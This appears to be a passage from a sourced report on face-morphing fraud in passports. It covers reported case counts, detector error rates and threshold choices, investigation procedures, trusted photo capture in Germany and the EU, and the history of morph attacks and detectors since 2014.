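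The impostors in this scheme were migrants who had paid, whereas the impostor in the research literature is usually a wanted criminal. Frøy Løvåsdal of the Norwegian police is also concerned that morphing will help labour crime, modern slavery and terrorism, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*.

The Slovenian police seem to have used other records to confirm a traveller's identity, since Ngan's list of countermeasures gives Slovenia as the example of checking against an additional data source. Once officers recognise one scheme, they can find more of its customers, so 40 cases from one service may reflect a single discovery. These cases show that organised morphing fraud exists, but officers at an airport with no reported cases may not have made that first discovery.

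### The Australian visa app

Travellers use an Australian government app to apply for an Electronic Travel Authority, a type of visa, on their own phones. The app takes live pictures of the applicant and records the passport photo. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, a talk at a NIST conference in April 2025, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs described attempts to get around the live picture.

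Most of the examples were crude, such as a photo of a screen. In a more sophisticated group, the same man's head and yellow shirt appeared each time, and the traveller's features seemed to be blended into the middle of his head. Prince saw clear signs of morphing and possibly of generative AI, but added that "lacking ground truth we cannot be certain". Ground truth here would mean the original pictures or an admission from whoever made the images.

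Even if Prince's suspicion is right, these are not cases of two people sharing a passport. The suspect image replaced the live picture, and the passport photo may have been bona fide. Prince suspects that most breaches of the live-picture rule came from travel or immigration agents who are paid to handle visa applications. An agent might submit such an image for a real customer travelling under their own name, with the second face included only to help it pass the app's quality checks. The department would still have been unable to be sure that the applicant was present, but nobody would necessarily have travelled under a false identity.

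### A thousand cases or a few dozen

Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have discovered over 1,000 passports with morphed photos. The article states this in its own words rather than quoting Busch. Ferrara and colleagues, including Busch, had already listed "1000+ reported cases" in their 2022 presentation, without giving a source.

The figure may come from Germany. Schwarz, Schwarz and Creutzburg (2021), in *Improving Detection of Manipulated Passport Photos*, cite a survey of experts at the Security Printers Conference, which estimated that at least 1,000 morphed passports had been detected in Germany in five years. If this is the origin, later accounts changed Germany to Europe and dropped the five-year limit. The original figure would also be an estimate by conference participants rather than a police count, and several participants may have known of the same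 cases.

The iMARS project surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border authorities and federal police. According to Biometric Update, about half had never discovered a morph and the others had found between one and five each, for a total of roughly 10 to 50. People, not software, had found most of them. Some of the agencies had recorded more than a hundred photos with other kinds of manipulation, so they were detecting altered photos but recognising few as morphs. The title of the Biometric Update article refers to growth in incidents, but a single survey cannot show a trend.

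Polls at two NIST conferences gave higher numbers. In 2020, 15% of respondents said their country or organisation had detected more than 500 morphs in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem*. In a later poll about 2024 alone, ten of 112 respondents reported more than 200 incidents and another six reported at least 50, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

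| Who reported | Period | Area | Morphs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police at Ljubljana airport | 12 months to September 2021 | One airport | More than 40 |
| Experts at the Security Printers Conference | Five years, ending by 2021 | Germany | At least 1,000 |
| Agencies in the iMARS survey | Any time | 19 countries | None at about half, 1 to 5 at each of the others |
| Audience at NIST's 2020 conference | Five years | Respondent's country or organisation | 1 to 10 (61% of respondents), 51 to 500 (10%), more than 500 (15%) |
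| 112 respondents at a later NIST conference | 2024 | Not stated | More than 200 (10 people), at least 50 (6 people) |

If the last 16 respondents all saw different incidents, they saw at least 2,300 in one year, more than twice the supposed total for Europe. But colleagues may have reported the same incidents, which was especially likely in 2020 because that year's question covered a whole country or organisation. Some respondents may also have counted failed attempts at remote identity checks, which never involve a passport office or a border.

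The figure of 1,000 and the iMARS survey can both be right if a few agencies find most of the cases, as the other figures suggest. Most respondents in 2020 knew of no more than ten cases, while a minority knew of hundreds. Ljubljana airport found more than 40 in a year, about as many as all the iMARS respondents together could have reported. Either the Slovenian police did not take part or their cases did not reach the person who answered. The same applies to any German agency with hundreds of cases, so a survey of 20 agencies can easily miss most of the total.

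Different definitions could also widen the gap. An expert might count a forged passport like the one from 2013, or a composite like those in the Australian app, as morphing, while an agency might classify both as other kinds of manipulation.

The two figures are therefore compatible, but the iMARS figure has better evidence because agencies reported their own cases, though the sample was small. The figure of 1,000 has no published list of cases behind it, and its scope varies between accounts. The Slovenian count is the best supported because a police force reported it for a stated place and period.

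### Frontex's risk analyses

Frontex analyses the risks at the EU's external borders every year, but its public summaries do not give a better total. Its *Risk Analysis for 2026/2027* (2026), published in June, covers the year to the third quarter of 2027. According to VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks*, Frontex expects some smuggling networks to respond to the EU's new Entry/Exit System with fake documents, fraudulently obtained documents and genuine documents used by impostors. Neither Frontex's online summary nor the VisasNews article mentions morphing.

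A passport with a morph can fall into either of the last two categories. Both also include other kinds of fraud, so a total for either would not reveal the number of morphs.

The Entry/Exit System records the movements of non-EU nationals, so it would not register an impostor whom officers accept as an EU citizen. In 2022, Ferrara and colleagues named the system as one reason morphed passports would have a major impact on border security.

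The previous year's analysis was similar. Riehle (2025), in *Frontex Annual Risk Analysis 2025/2026*, summarises its findings on air borders as a rise in forged documents, visa abuse and the use of less-controlled airports. Frontex's *Annual Risk Analysis 2025* (2025) also describes systematic checks with biometric data as essential for detecting high-risk travellers, though a morph can defeat a face check.

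More detailed figures may exist but are not public. The released version of a presentation on Frontex's *European Union Document-Fraud Risk Analysis Report 2024* (2024) has a slide headed "Detections of fraudsters at the External Borders" with no numbers on it.

### Why detected cases do not give the prevalence

The prevalence of morphs is the share of passport photos that are morphs, either among all the passports a country has issued or among those presented at a border. Neither share can be calculated from the number of detected cases alone, because that number also depends on how likely a check is to expose a morph. If the Slovenian police caught half of the morphs that passed through the airport, there were about 80, but if they caught one in a hundred, there were about 4,000.

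Nobody knows the real proportion, because an undetected morph leaves the same records as an honest traveller. The office has an approved application on file, and the gate logs a successful match. Busch was asked in October 2025 how frequent morphing attacks are and replied, "It is impossible to answer," according to Biometric Update.

The detected cases are also unrepresentative. Morphs found by eye probably have visible flaws or a poor likeness, and police find travellers whose papers or behaviour raised suspicion for other reasons. The statistics are therefore least likely to include good morphs used by travellers who raise no suspicion.

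A rise in reported cases is equally hard to interpret, because an agency that trains its officers may find more morphs even if the number in circulation falls. Schwarz and colleagues report indications of many undetected cases and suggest that poor detection explains them. This is plausible, but poor detection shows only that many morphs could have gone unnoticed.

The lack of a reliable estimate of how common morphs are makes it harder to set a detector's threshold. In two of the scenarios Ngan and Grother use to explain how to set one, the agency has already estimated the prevalence of morphs. They say this is hard to do without a detector, so an agency would need to run a detector to learn how to set its threshold.

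### How an agency could measure prevalence

A passport office could run a detector over a random sample of the photos it already holds. The sample has to be random because photos that had already aroused suspicion would overstate the problem. If *p* is the prevalence,

share flagged = *p* · (1 − MACER) + (1 − *p*) · BSCER

and therefore

*p* = (share flagged − BSCER) / (1 − MACER − BSCER)

Suppose a sample of one million photos contains 100 morphs, and the detector has a miss rate of 28% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 72 morphs and 9,999 bona fide photos, which together make up 1.0071% of the sample. The formula then gives the correct prevalence of one in 10,000.

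This works only if the office knows the false alarm rate almost exactly. If the rate on its own photos is really 1.1%, the detector flags 11,071 photos, and the formula gives about 1,500 morphs instead of 100. If it is 0.9%, the estimate is below zero. An office could not rely on a published rate, because false alarm rates differed widely across NIST's sets of bona fide photos. If morphing is that rare, an office cannot estimate how common it is from the number of flags alone.

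Investigators would have to examine the flagged photos. When a single-image detector raises an alarm, Ngan and Grother suggest steps such as inspecting the picture, comparing it with earlier photos of the same person and asking the person to have a new photo taken under trusted conditions. The number of confirmed morphs is a minimum, because the detector misses some. Dividing that number by the share of morphs the detector catches gives an estimate of the total, so 72 confirmed cases at a detection rate of 72% would mean about 100 morphs in all.

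This would be expensive, because about 10,000 photos would need investigating in the example. A stricter threshold would reduce the work but miss more morphs, so the estimate would depend more on the assumed detection rate.

A smaller audit could at least set an upper limit on prevalence. If investigators checked 3,000 randomly chosen passports and found no morphs, the prevalence would probably be below 0.1%, and 30,000 clean passports would lower the limit to 0.01%. Each check would have to be close to conclusive, which is difficult because, for a morphed passport, the person who answered the office's invitation would be the accomplice, who is harder to detect than the other contributor to the morph.

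Countries that have introduced trusted capture could collect much of the evidence through ordinary renewals. Each renewal produces a trusted photo that the passport office can compare with the one in the old passport. Over a full validity period, these comparisons would cover most of the passports issued under the old rules, although ageing would cause false alarms.

A detector running silently alongside border gates would measure how often people travel on morphed passports. It would count a passport ten times if an impostor used it ten times, whereas a search of an office's archive would count it only once.

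Australia already uses a form of random checking. Prince describes staff examining samples of applications that nobody would normally review, with scores both above and below the thresholds. These samples can reveal attacks that the automated checks accept, and a record of how many applications staff examined would make it possible to calculate a rate from the findings.

Any estimate that relies on a detection rate also requires knowing how well detectors catch the morphs fraudsters actually use. In a paper for Frontex's 2019 conference, Busch, Caillebotte, Seidel and colleagues asked Frontex to encourage border agencies to give real cases to the University of Bologna for a new benchmark. They especially wanted cases with up to ten years between the passport photo and the live picture, which their own test data lacked.

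Even the Slovenian cases would be a useful start for testing detectors. If a detector caught 30 of 40 such morphs, its true detection rate for that kind of morph would probably be between about 60% and 86%.

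## What detector error rates mean at a passport office and a border gate

Most people who set off a morph detector are honest, even if the detector is good, because nearly everyone it examines is honest. The exact share depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows, so any calculation has to assume a figure.

### How many alarms are real

Biometric Update's May 2026 report describes a detector that catches 72% of morphs with a 1% false alarm rate. If 100 of every million travellers carry a morph, such a detector would flag 72 of them and 9,999 honest travellers, so about one alarm in 140 would be real.

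For any prevalence *p*,

share of alarms that are real = *p* · (1 − MACER) / [*p* · (1 − MACER) + (1 − *p*) · BSCER]

The same detector gives very different results at other assumed rates.

| Morphs per million travellers | Morphs flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,390 |
| 100 | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 9,990 | 1 in 15 |
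| 10,000 | 7,200 | 9,900 | 1 in 2.4 |

An agency does not know which row applies to its border, but the number of honest people flagged barely changes from row to row, so the agency can at least plan for that workload.

The lack of an alarm is only mildly reassuring. In the second row, 28 of the 989,929 travellers who raise no alarm carry a morph, or about one in 35,000, compared with one in 10,000 before the check.

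Improving a detector helps most when it lowers the false alarm rate. The next table keeps the assumption of 100 morphs per million and uses error rates from earlier tests and claims. It also includes a target of 2% missed morphs and 2% false alarms, which experts consider workable for low-quality morphs, according to Biometric Update.

| Error rates | Morphs flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Real alarms |
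|---|---|---|---|
| 72% caught, 1% false alarms | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms (the top of NIST's 2025 range) | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 98% caught, 2% false alarms (the experts' target) | 98 | 19,998 | 1 in 205 |
| 94% caught, 4% false alarms (advertised by secunet) | 94 | 39,996 | 1 in 427 |
| 83% caught, 0.1% false alarms (NIST's search of earlier photos, renewals only) | 83 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

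The figures are worse for first applications, where an office usually depends on single-image detection. NIST's detection rate for morphs from unfamiliar software is well below 40%, so a detector would catch fewer than 40 morphs for the same 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 250 would be real.

Ricardo Neisse of Frontex argues in Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks* that a detector whose error rates seem too high may still help border guards when they combine it with other signs of risk. The first table supports this. If other information picks out a group in which one person in 100 carries a morph, about two alarms in five are real. The benefit depends on whether those signs point to morph users, who travel on genuine documents in a name with no criminal record.

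### Choosing a threshold

At Frontex's 2019 conference, Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office asked the audience what false rejection rate it would tolerate from morph detection. The answers ranged from 0.1% to 10%, but most people wanted less than 2%, according to the Frontex proceedings. An earlier NIST poll had put the limit below 1%. In 2020, Biometric Update quoted Ngan's concern that owners of a system with too many alarms would turn morph detection off.

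In their August 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to the risk of fraud, the staff available and their tolerance for false alarms. With a high threshold, the detector flags only photos that look very suspicious, which suits places where morphs are probably rare. A low threshold suits places where fraud is more likely and staff can handle the extra alarms. They illustrate the choice with three settings.

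A passport agency sets its morph detector's threshold so that its reviewers can handle the daily number of false alarms. An agency with 4,000 applications a day and time to examine 20 of them needs a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how common morphs are, though Ngan and Grother's agency has already made one. The estimate matters for deciding whether 20 examinations a day are worth paying for, since they may turn up a morph every week or one in several years. Published tests can suggest a starting threshold, which the agency then adjusts after trials on its own photos.

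At an automated border control gate, most travellers are using their own passports, and operators normally set the gate to reject few of them. A morph detector adds rejections. Ngan and Grother suggest that the agency could compensate by making the face matcher slightly less strict, although it would then accept more impostors.

They also suggest that a gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries where officials take the photo. This would spare many honest travellers a false alarm, but the gate would also have to check the date of issue, because a passport issued before officials began taking the photos can still contain one that the applicant supplied.

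A record in the passport itself would be more precise. In a paper for the 2019 conference, Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues proposed storing the camera's certification scheme alongside the face image, using a new international data format. Seidel told a workshop in 2025 that inspection systems were supposed to be able to read that format from January 2026, but states do not have to use it in new passports until 2030.

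**Remote enrolment.** When applicants enrol from home, the agency can set a low threshold and send everyone the detector flags to a staffed office. A false alarm means an honest applicant has to make a trip. Ngan and Grother note that this assumes an office within reach, so it is less suitable for people who live far from one.

### Adding a detector to a matcher

An honest traveller at a gate with both programs has to pass both. If their errors are unrelated, the share of honest travellers rejected is

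total rejections = 1 − (1 − FNMR) · (1 − BSCER)

With an FNMR of 2% and a false alarm rate of 1%, 2.98% of honest travellers are sent to an officer if the two errors are independent. At a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, the detector raises the number sent from 200 to 298. The increase is smaller if the same people tend to fail both checks, as might happen when a poor passport photo both lowers the match score and triggers the detector. In the best case, everyone the detector flags would have failed the match anyway, and the total stays at 200.

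Making the matcher less strict can bring the total back down. In this example, its FNMR would have to fall from 2% to about 1%. For the invented matcher in the first section, that means a threshold between 0.50, where it accepts 0.1% of impostors, and 0.40, where it accepts 1%. The gate would then admit several times as many ordinary lookalikes to catch morphs. It would also let more morphs past the matcher, since they too would need a lower score. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many impostors use morphs and how many borrow a passport.

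Panzino, la Cava and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Integration of Morph Attack Detection in Automated Face Recognition Systems*, put this dependence into a formula. They define a global false match rate,

GFMR = FMR · (1 − *w*) + IAPAR · *w*

where IAPAR is the share of morph attempts that get past both programs and *w* is the assumed probability that an attack uses a morph. Suppose the FMR is 0.1% and 15% of morph attempts get through. If *w* is 1%, the combined rate is 0.25%, but if *w* is 50%, it is 7.55%. The same equipment can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on a number that nobody has measured.

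Panzino and colleagues then simulated gates where a single-image detector checks the passport photo before a matcher compares it with the traveller. They combined four detectors with two openly available matchers. The table shows results for FaceNet, the better matcher, on two collections of morphs. Each figure is the whole system's equal error rate, averaged over different values of *w*, with the detector's threshold set so that it misses 1%, 10% or 20% of morphs.

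| Detector | FRLL: 1% missed | FRLL: 10% missed | FRLL: 20% missed | AMSL: 1% missed | AMSL: 10% missed | AMSL: 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (neural network) | 16.0% | 16.6% | 3.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| VGG19 (neural network) | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| BSIF (texture) | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 49.9% | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| LBP (texture) | 16.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 49.8% | 48.1% | 30.9% |

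Requiring the detector to miss fewer morphs usually made the whole system worse. On AMSL, whose morphs have few visible flaws, every combination of detector and matcher was about as good as guessing when the detector could miss only 1% of morphs, presumably because it had to flag nearly every photo to meet that limit. At the most lenient setting, AlexNet gave a slightly better system than VGG19, although it was the weaker network alone. Panzino and colleagues conclude that the best detector and the best matcher do not necessarily make the best pair, and that some detectors are too weak to be worth adding.

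The experiment probably exaggerates how well the systems work. Compared with running the two programs together, the simulation underestimated the share of morph attempts getting through by about seven percentage points on average. Each test round had only 20 genuine comparisons, between studio portraits. FaceNet was unusually strong on these pictures without a detector. When it was set to reject 1% of genuine attempts, it accepted only 1.9% of the FRLL morph attempts, so a detector could improve that result only slightly.

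One finding does favour combining a detector with a face matcher. Detectors missed realistic morphs more often than cruder ones, but FaceNet and VGGFace rejected the realistic morphs more often because they resembled the contributors less. The combination may help less when the detector is a differential one built on face recognition, since it uses much of the same evidence as the matcher.

### What happens after an alarm

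An alarm starts an investigation, and because only one alarm in 140 is real, the procedure has to put little burden on honest people. It also cannot rely on an officer just looking at the photo, because people are poor at recognising realistic morphs. At the 2019 conference, the Australian researcher Rebecca Heyer urged agencies to decide in advance who would verify a detector's alarms.

When a single-image detector flags an application photo at a passport office, Ngan and Grother suggest that an investigator first look for visible flaws in the skin texture and around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. If the applicant sent a digital file, its metadata may conflict with the application, for example about when or where the picture was taken. For a renewal, the investigator retrieves the applicant's earlier photos and compares each with the new one, using a differential detector and a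 matcher as well as checking by eye. A search of the whole database may turn up a second person. The office then rejects the application, keeps the evidence and requests a trusted photo, if possible by having the applicant come in.

The last step prevents the impostor from travelling even if the investigation is inconclusive. An honest applicant loses some time but still gets a passport, and an accomplice gets a passport that shows only the accomplice.

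Ngan and Grother also describe running several of these checks on every application and escalating when they agree. Suppose an agency escalates only when two checks both flag a photo, and each catches 72% of morphs with 1% false alarms. If their errors were unrelated, together they would flag 52 of the 100 morphs and about 100 honest people in a million, so one alarm in three would be real. Real checks would do worse, because a poor or old photo can cause false alarms in several of them at once.

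Comparing a renewal photo with earlier ones can fail if the old photo is also a morph. Heyer's department studied this case, which it called a "morph persona", and concluded that neither face recognition software nor human experts were likely to notice it at renewal.

A border officer can take new pictures of the traveller. If a differential detector flags a passport photo at a gate, Ngan and Grother suggest sending the traveller to a second inspection. There, staff look for flaws in the passport photo and for features that don't match the traveller's, such as scars, moles and ear shape. None of these signs is conclusive, since a scar may be newer than the passport and make-up can hide a mole. Staff can also run a single-image detector on the passport photo.

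The officer next takes a good new photo of the traveller and runs the differential detector on two pairs: the passport photo with the new photo, and the passport photo with the gate's picture. The second pair is tested again because the inspection desk may have a different version of the software from the gate. A matcher then compares the three images. Ngan and Grother expect the passport photo to match the new photo better than it matched the gate's picture, and the two pictures from the same day to match best. Invented scores for a passport issued two years ago show how this helps.

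| Images compared | Honest traveller | Impostor with a morph |
|---|---|---|
| Passport photo and gate picture | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Passport photo and new photo | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gate picture and new photo | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The honest traveller scored low because the gate picture was poor, and a better picture largely corrects the score. The impostor's score hardly improves with a better picture because the problem is in the passport photo. If the passport were nine years old, ageing could explain a score of 0.50 just as well.

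### Fingerprints as a second check

Checking a different biometric avoids the difficulty of judging faces. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing the traveller's fingerprints or irises with those in the passport, if it contains them. At the 2026 workshop, Ngan also mentioned Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of checking more than one biometric.

At a gate with 10,000 false alarms per million travellers, a fingerprint check would quickly clear most honest people and would expose an impostor. It would not expose the morph if the accomplice used the passport, and many passports have no fingerprints. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues wanted Europe to press for a second mandatory biometric in passports worldwide.

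EU rules allow this use for identity cards, which EU citizens can also use to cross borders. The preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) advises member states to check the face first, and the fingerprints where necessary to confirm the document or the holder's identity beyond doubt. If a biometric check does not confirm them, qualified staff should carry out a compulsory manual check. This wording most clearly covers a failed match. With a morph, the match succeeds and a separate program raises the alarm, so an agency would have to decide whether to treat the alarm as a failure to confirm identity.

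The EU's Entry/Exit System could make it harder for two people to share a non-EU passport. Olivier Onidi of the European Commission told the 2019 conference that the system would require two biometric identifiers from travellers. If the first user's fingerprints are on record with the passport, a second user should fail the comparison. The system would not detect a morph if only one contributor ever travelled to the EU on that passport.

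### Silent pilots

Ngan recommends silent pilots, in which the gate operates as before and staff investigate alarms afterwards, so nobody misses a flight because of a false alarm.

An agency would learn its own false alarm rate quickly and without investigating any cases, which matters because that rate varies so much between sets of photos. If morphs are as rare as one in 10,000, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of travellers flagged, so that share is almost the same as the false alarm rate. With 1,000 alarms among 100,000 travellers, the true rate would probably be between 0.94% and 1.06%.

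Investigating flagged cases is harder in a pilot than at a live checkpoint, because the traveller, impostor or not, has already crossed the border. Staff cannot take another photo or compare fingerprints. They have only the passport photo, the gate photo and whatever records they can obtain, such as earlier photos from the issuing country. A pilot also cannot measure how many morphs the detector misses unless the agency examines a sample of travellers it did not flag.

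Data protection is a further obstacle in Europe. According to the preamble of the Council of the European Union's regulation, authorities should delete a facial image read from an identity card as soon as they have finished verifying it, unless another law allows them to keep it. An agency would need such a law to keep images from flagged identity cards for an investigation weeks later.

A pilot at a passport office is simpler because the office already has the application on file and can still contact the applicant. The office could hold suspicious cases before printing the passports, but the trial would then no longer be silent for those applicants.

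### Keeping morphs out at the source

According to NIST, the most effective defense is to keep people from submitting manipulated photos. Trusted capture does this for every kind of morph, including kinds no detector was trained on, and honest applicants face no false alarms.

The most secure option is a photo taken in front of an official. To reduce applicants' travel, Ngan and Grother suggest using trained and vetted photographers at places such as town halls or post offices, who would send the picture directly to the issuing agency. Unattended photo booths and secure phone apps are less trustworthy, and they need protection against tampering and against people showing the camera a morph on a screen. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues warn that even at a staffed office, an applicant might wear a mask made from a morphed face.

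Germany changed its rules because of morphing. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen* (2020), the federal government told parliament that no reliable check for morphs existed at the time, especially for photos that had been printed and scanned. It had considered allowing only photos taken at the issuing office, which it saw as the most secure option, but rejected this because of the economic effect on photo shops.

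The law, passed in December 2020, lets applicants have the picture taken at the office or by a photographer, who takes it digitally and sends it to the office through a secure channel. The photo rules took effect on 1 May 2025. heise online's *Digital photos only* reports that they cover passports, identity cards, residence permits and travel documents for refugees and stateless people, and that photographers need certification. Germans abroad have the picture taken at the office that issues the passport, though paper photos are still possible in exceptional cases.

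The change did not happen everywhere at once. Stadt Siegen, a city administration in western Germany, told applicants for residence permits that its photo terminals would probably not be ready by 1 May because the state printer, the Bundesdruckerei, was late with deliveries. By autumn 2025, the Bundesdruckerei's devices were in about 5,500 locations, according to Biometric Update. They record a one-second video, choose the best of up to 30 images and test for presentation attacks. About half the photos for live enrolments in August came from on-site devices, and the rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. Biometric Update does not explain what staff were scanning, but scanning printed photos supplied by applicants would reopen the route that lawmakers wanted to close.

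Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* argues that digital photos alone do not remove the risk of morphing. The institute develops software to detect manipulated photos, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound because a digital file is as easy to morph as a print. The protection comes from knowing who took the picture and sending it securely to the passport office. Under the German system, it also depends partly on the honesty of private photographers.

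### Which countries still accept submitted photos

Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most European states used photos supplied by applicants, while Norway and Sweden already took the photos themselves. Ireland let people apply for its passport card by smartphone. The United States still accepts printed photos by post.

The most recent official count for the EU covers identity cards. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2023), 12 of the 25 member states that issue them reported taking the facial image live, though some of the 12 also accepted a photo from the applicant. The Commission did not name the states. Germany's change came later, so the number may now be higher.

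EU law has encouraged trusted capture but not required it. The preamble to the EU's 2019 identity card rules said that member states "could consider" live enrolment. Seidel told the Frontex conference that this wording was too weak and had come from member states' own input. The 2025 regulation, which strengthens security for identity cards and residence documents, has the same phrase in its preamble. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues had called for a European regulation that would oblige every member state to switch.

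Under the preamble to the 2025 regulation, states should erase, within 90 days of issuing an identity card, the biometric data they collected to make it, unless EU or national law requires further processing. The regulation gives no legal basis for national databases. An office that has erased its copies cannot compare a renewal photo with a series of earlier ones or search an archive for the second contributor, so those detection methods depend on national law.

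### What trusted capture costs

In the German bill, the federal government estimated that equipping nearly all of the roughly 6,115 issuing offices would take about 9,500 devices, with 7,500 at officials' desks and 2,000 as self-service terminals. It put the five-year cost, including development, installation, support and replacements, at about €171 million, or €18,000 per device.

The government planned to recover this through a €6 fee from people who had their photo taken at the office. It expected to issue about 57 million documents in five years and assumed that half of the applicants would choose this option, which gives €171 million, or €3 per document issued. People who use the office also save the price of a private photo, which the government put at €10 on average. For photographers, it estimated a one-off cost of up to €13.5 million and up to €2.75 million a year if they transmitted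 photos through a cloud service.

A supplier told the 2025 workshop that offices have to keep the devices in view at all times, which ruled out many lobbies and waiting rooms. Applicants in remote areas and citizens abroad may have to travel far. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues thought that renewal from home was the only feasible option for people living far from a consulate, and that it would need special precautions.

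Taking a trusted photo at enrolment also improves photo quality. The German government found that in some municipalities, up to 60% of the submitted photos that offices had accepted did not meet the biometric requirements. Johannes Merkle of secunet pointed out at an iMARS workshop that having a trusted photo from enrolment makes differential detection possible later.

Trusted capture does not affect passports already in circulation, which in Germany are valid for up to ten years. If a country issues the same number of ten-year passports every month, about 84% of those in circulation 19 months after a rule change still have photos taken under the old rules. After five years, 50% do.

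Passports from outside the EU will take longer to replace, because the EU cannot regulate how other states issue them. Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues expected morphs from those states to keep arriving at European borders well after the ten years were over. At the gate, only detection, a second biometric and the officer's inspection can catch them.

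## What attack and defence since 2014 show about AI as a gatekeeper

A border gate in 2026 may read a passport photo from 2016, so its morph detector has to recognise every kind of morph available to fraudsters in the past ten years. Researchers have introduced several new kinds in that time, and detectors' performance against each gives some idea of how far anyone can rely on AI to decide who gets through.

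### Each new kind of morph and the response

Nobody had published a morph detector when Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described the attack in 2014. Raghavendra, Raja and Busch published one based on image texture in 2016, and *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* still used the method for comparison in 2020.

GAN morphs followed in 2018. *MorDIFF* (Damer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these early images were hard to detect unless the detector had trained on them. The 2020 study tested four detectors trained on images from the same collection, and none of them made an error. It also introduced GAN morphs large enough for a passport, and the four detectors caught nearly all of those too.

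*Style Your Face Morph and Improve Your Face Morphing Attack Detector* (2020) raised the image quality of the older landmark morphs, and existing detectors performed significantly worse on them. Most of the detectors improved again after training on the new morphs. *ReGenMorph* (2021) combined the landmark and GAN approaches.

In January 2023, *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* reported that diffusion morphs were very difficult to detect when the detector had been trained only on other kinds of morph. A month later, Damer and colleagues tested six detectors (two networks, each trained separately on three collections) on a different set of diffusion morphs. More recently, *StableMorph* (2025) introduced new diffusion morphs.

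In the table, a detector "copes" if it has a low error rate on the new morphs in a published study, which is a much easier test than NIST's.

| Date | New morphs | Detectors at the time | Error rates on the new morphs | Time until a published detector coped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Landmark | None | No detector to measure | About two years |
| 2018 | Small GAN images | Trained on other morphs | High | Two years at most |
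| April 2020 | Landmark, with better image quality | Texture-based and neural | Much higher than on earlier landmark morphs | None (same paper) |
| July 2020 | Passport-size GAN images | Four, trained on the same collection | Equal error rates of 0% to 0.7%, against 1.6% to 15.4% for landmark morphs | None (same paper) |
| August 2021 | Landmark and GAN hybrid | Two methods, trained on various morphs | Low after training on landmark morphs, much higher after training on GAN morphs | None for some detectors |
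| Early 2023 | Diffusion | Neural networks trained on earlier morphs | Equal error rates of 5% to 95% | About a month for some detectors |
| November 2025 | Newer diffusion | Many, some built on large general-purpose networks | Reports on diffusion morphs conflict | Unsettled |

The range from 5% to 95% comes from a single network. Its equal error rate on the diffusion morphs was 5.3% after training on 40,000 synthetic images and 95.4%, far worse than guessing, after training on 211 images, some of them printed and scanned. Both training sets contained only landmark morphs, so neither version had seen a diffusion morph. The training data therefore mattered more here than the new kind of morph.

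Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, describe an "arms-race dynamic" in which each generation of morphs has fewer visible flaws and detectors validated on one generation routinely do worse on the next. There is good evidence that detectors do worse on newer morphs. Newer morphs also have fewer visible flaws, but that doesn't necessarily make them harder for software to detect, because software doesn't depend on what people can see. When *FD-MAD* (2026) compared several detectors, one set of landmark morphs was the hardest for them, while diffusion morphs were easy to separate from bona fide photos.

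By contrast, Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the May 2026 workshop that diffusion morphs are the most difficult to detect, according to Biometric Update. Its article doesn't specify which detectors or diffusion morphs Raja tested, so each finding could be right for the images tested.

Landmark morphs will stay in circulation for years, whichever kind is hardest to detect, so developers who keep retraining a detector on the latest morphs need it to keep catching the older ones. At the same workshop, Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia warned that systems which learn continually are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier skills as they acquire new ones. If a gate's detector lost its ability to catch landmark morphs, the gate would admit people on passports that an older version would have flagged.

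### Mostly researchers answering researchers

There is little public evidence of a strict arms race, in which fraudsters change their morphs in response to detectors and developers change their detectors in response to the morphs fraudsters submit. Ngan was still recommending silent pilots in May 2026, so fraudsters have had few working detectors to respond to. Developers train and test mainly on morphs that researchers made.

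Attack and defence since 2014 fit the pattern that *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) calls a proactive arms race. Researchers look for a system's weaknesses themselves, measure how much damage an attack would do, and then design countermeasures. Damer and colleagues describe their work this way, arguing that researchers should foresee new morphs before real attackers use them. The 2020 study of improved landmark morphs likewise aimed to be "a step ahead of the attacker".

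The same people often work on both attack and defence. The universities of Bologna and Darmstadt and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have all entered detectors in NIST's test, and researchers at each have also published on making morphs or on how well morphs fool matchers. A 2022 NIST slide lists five universities and one company as participants.

This work has given developers examples to train on, but it makes the response times in the table look shorter than they would be against real fraud. A researcher who invents a new kind of morph can supply thousands of labelled training examples the same afternoon. A passport office would get no examples from a fraudster and would first have to notice that the new morph existed.

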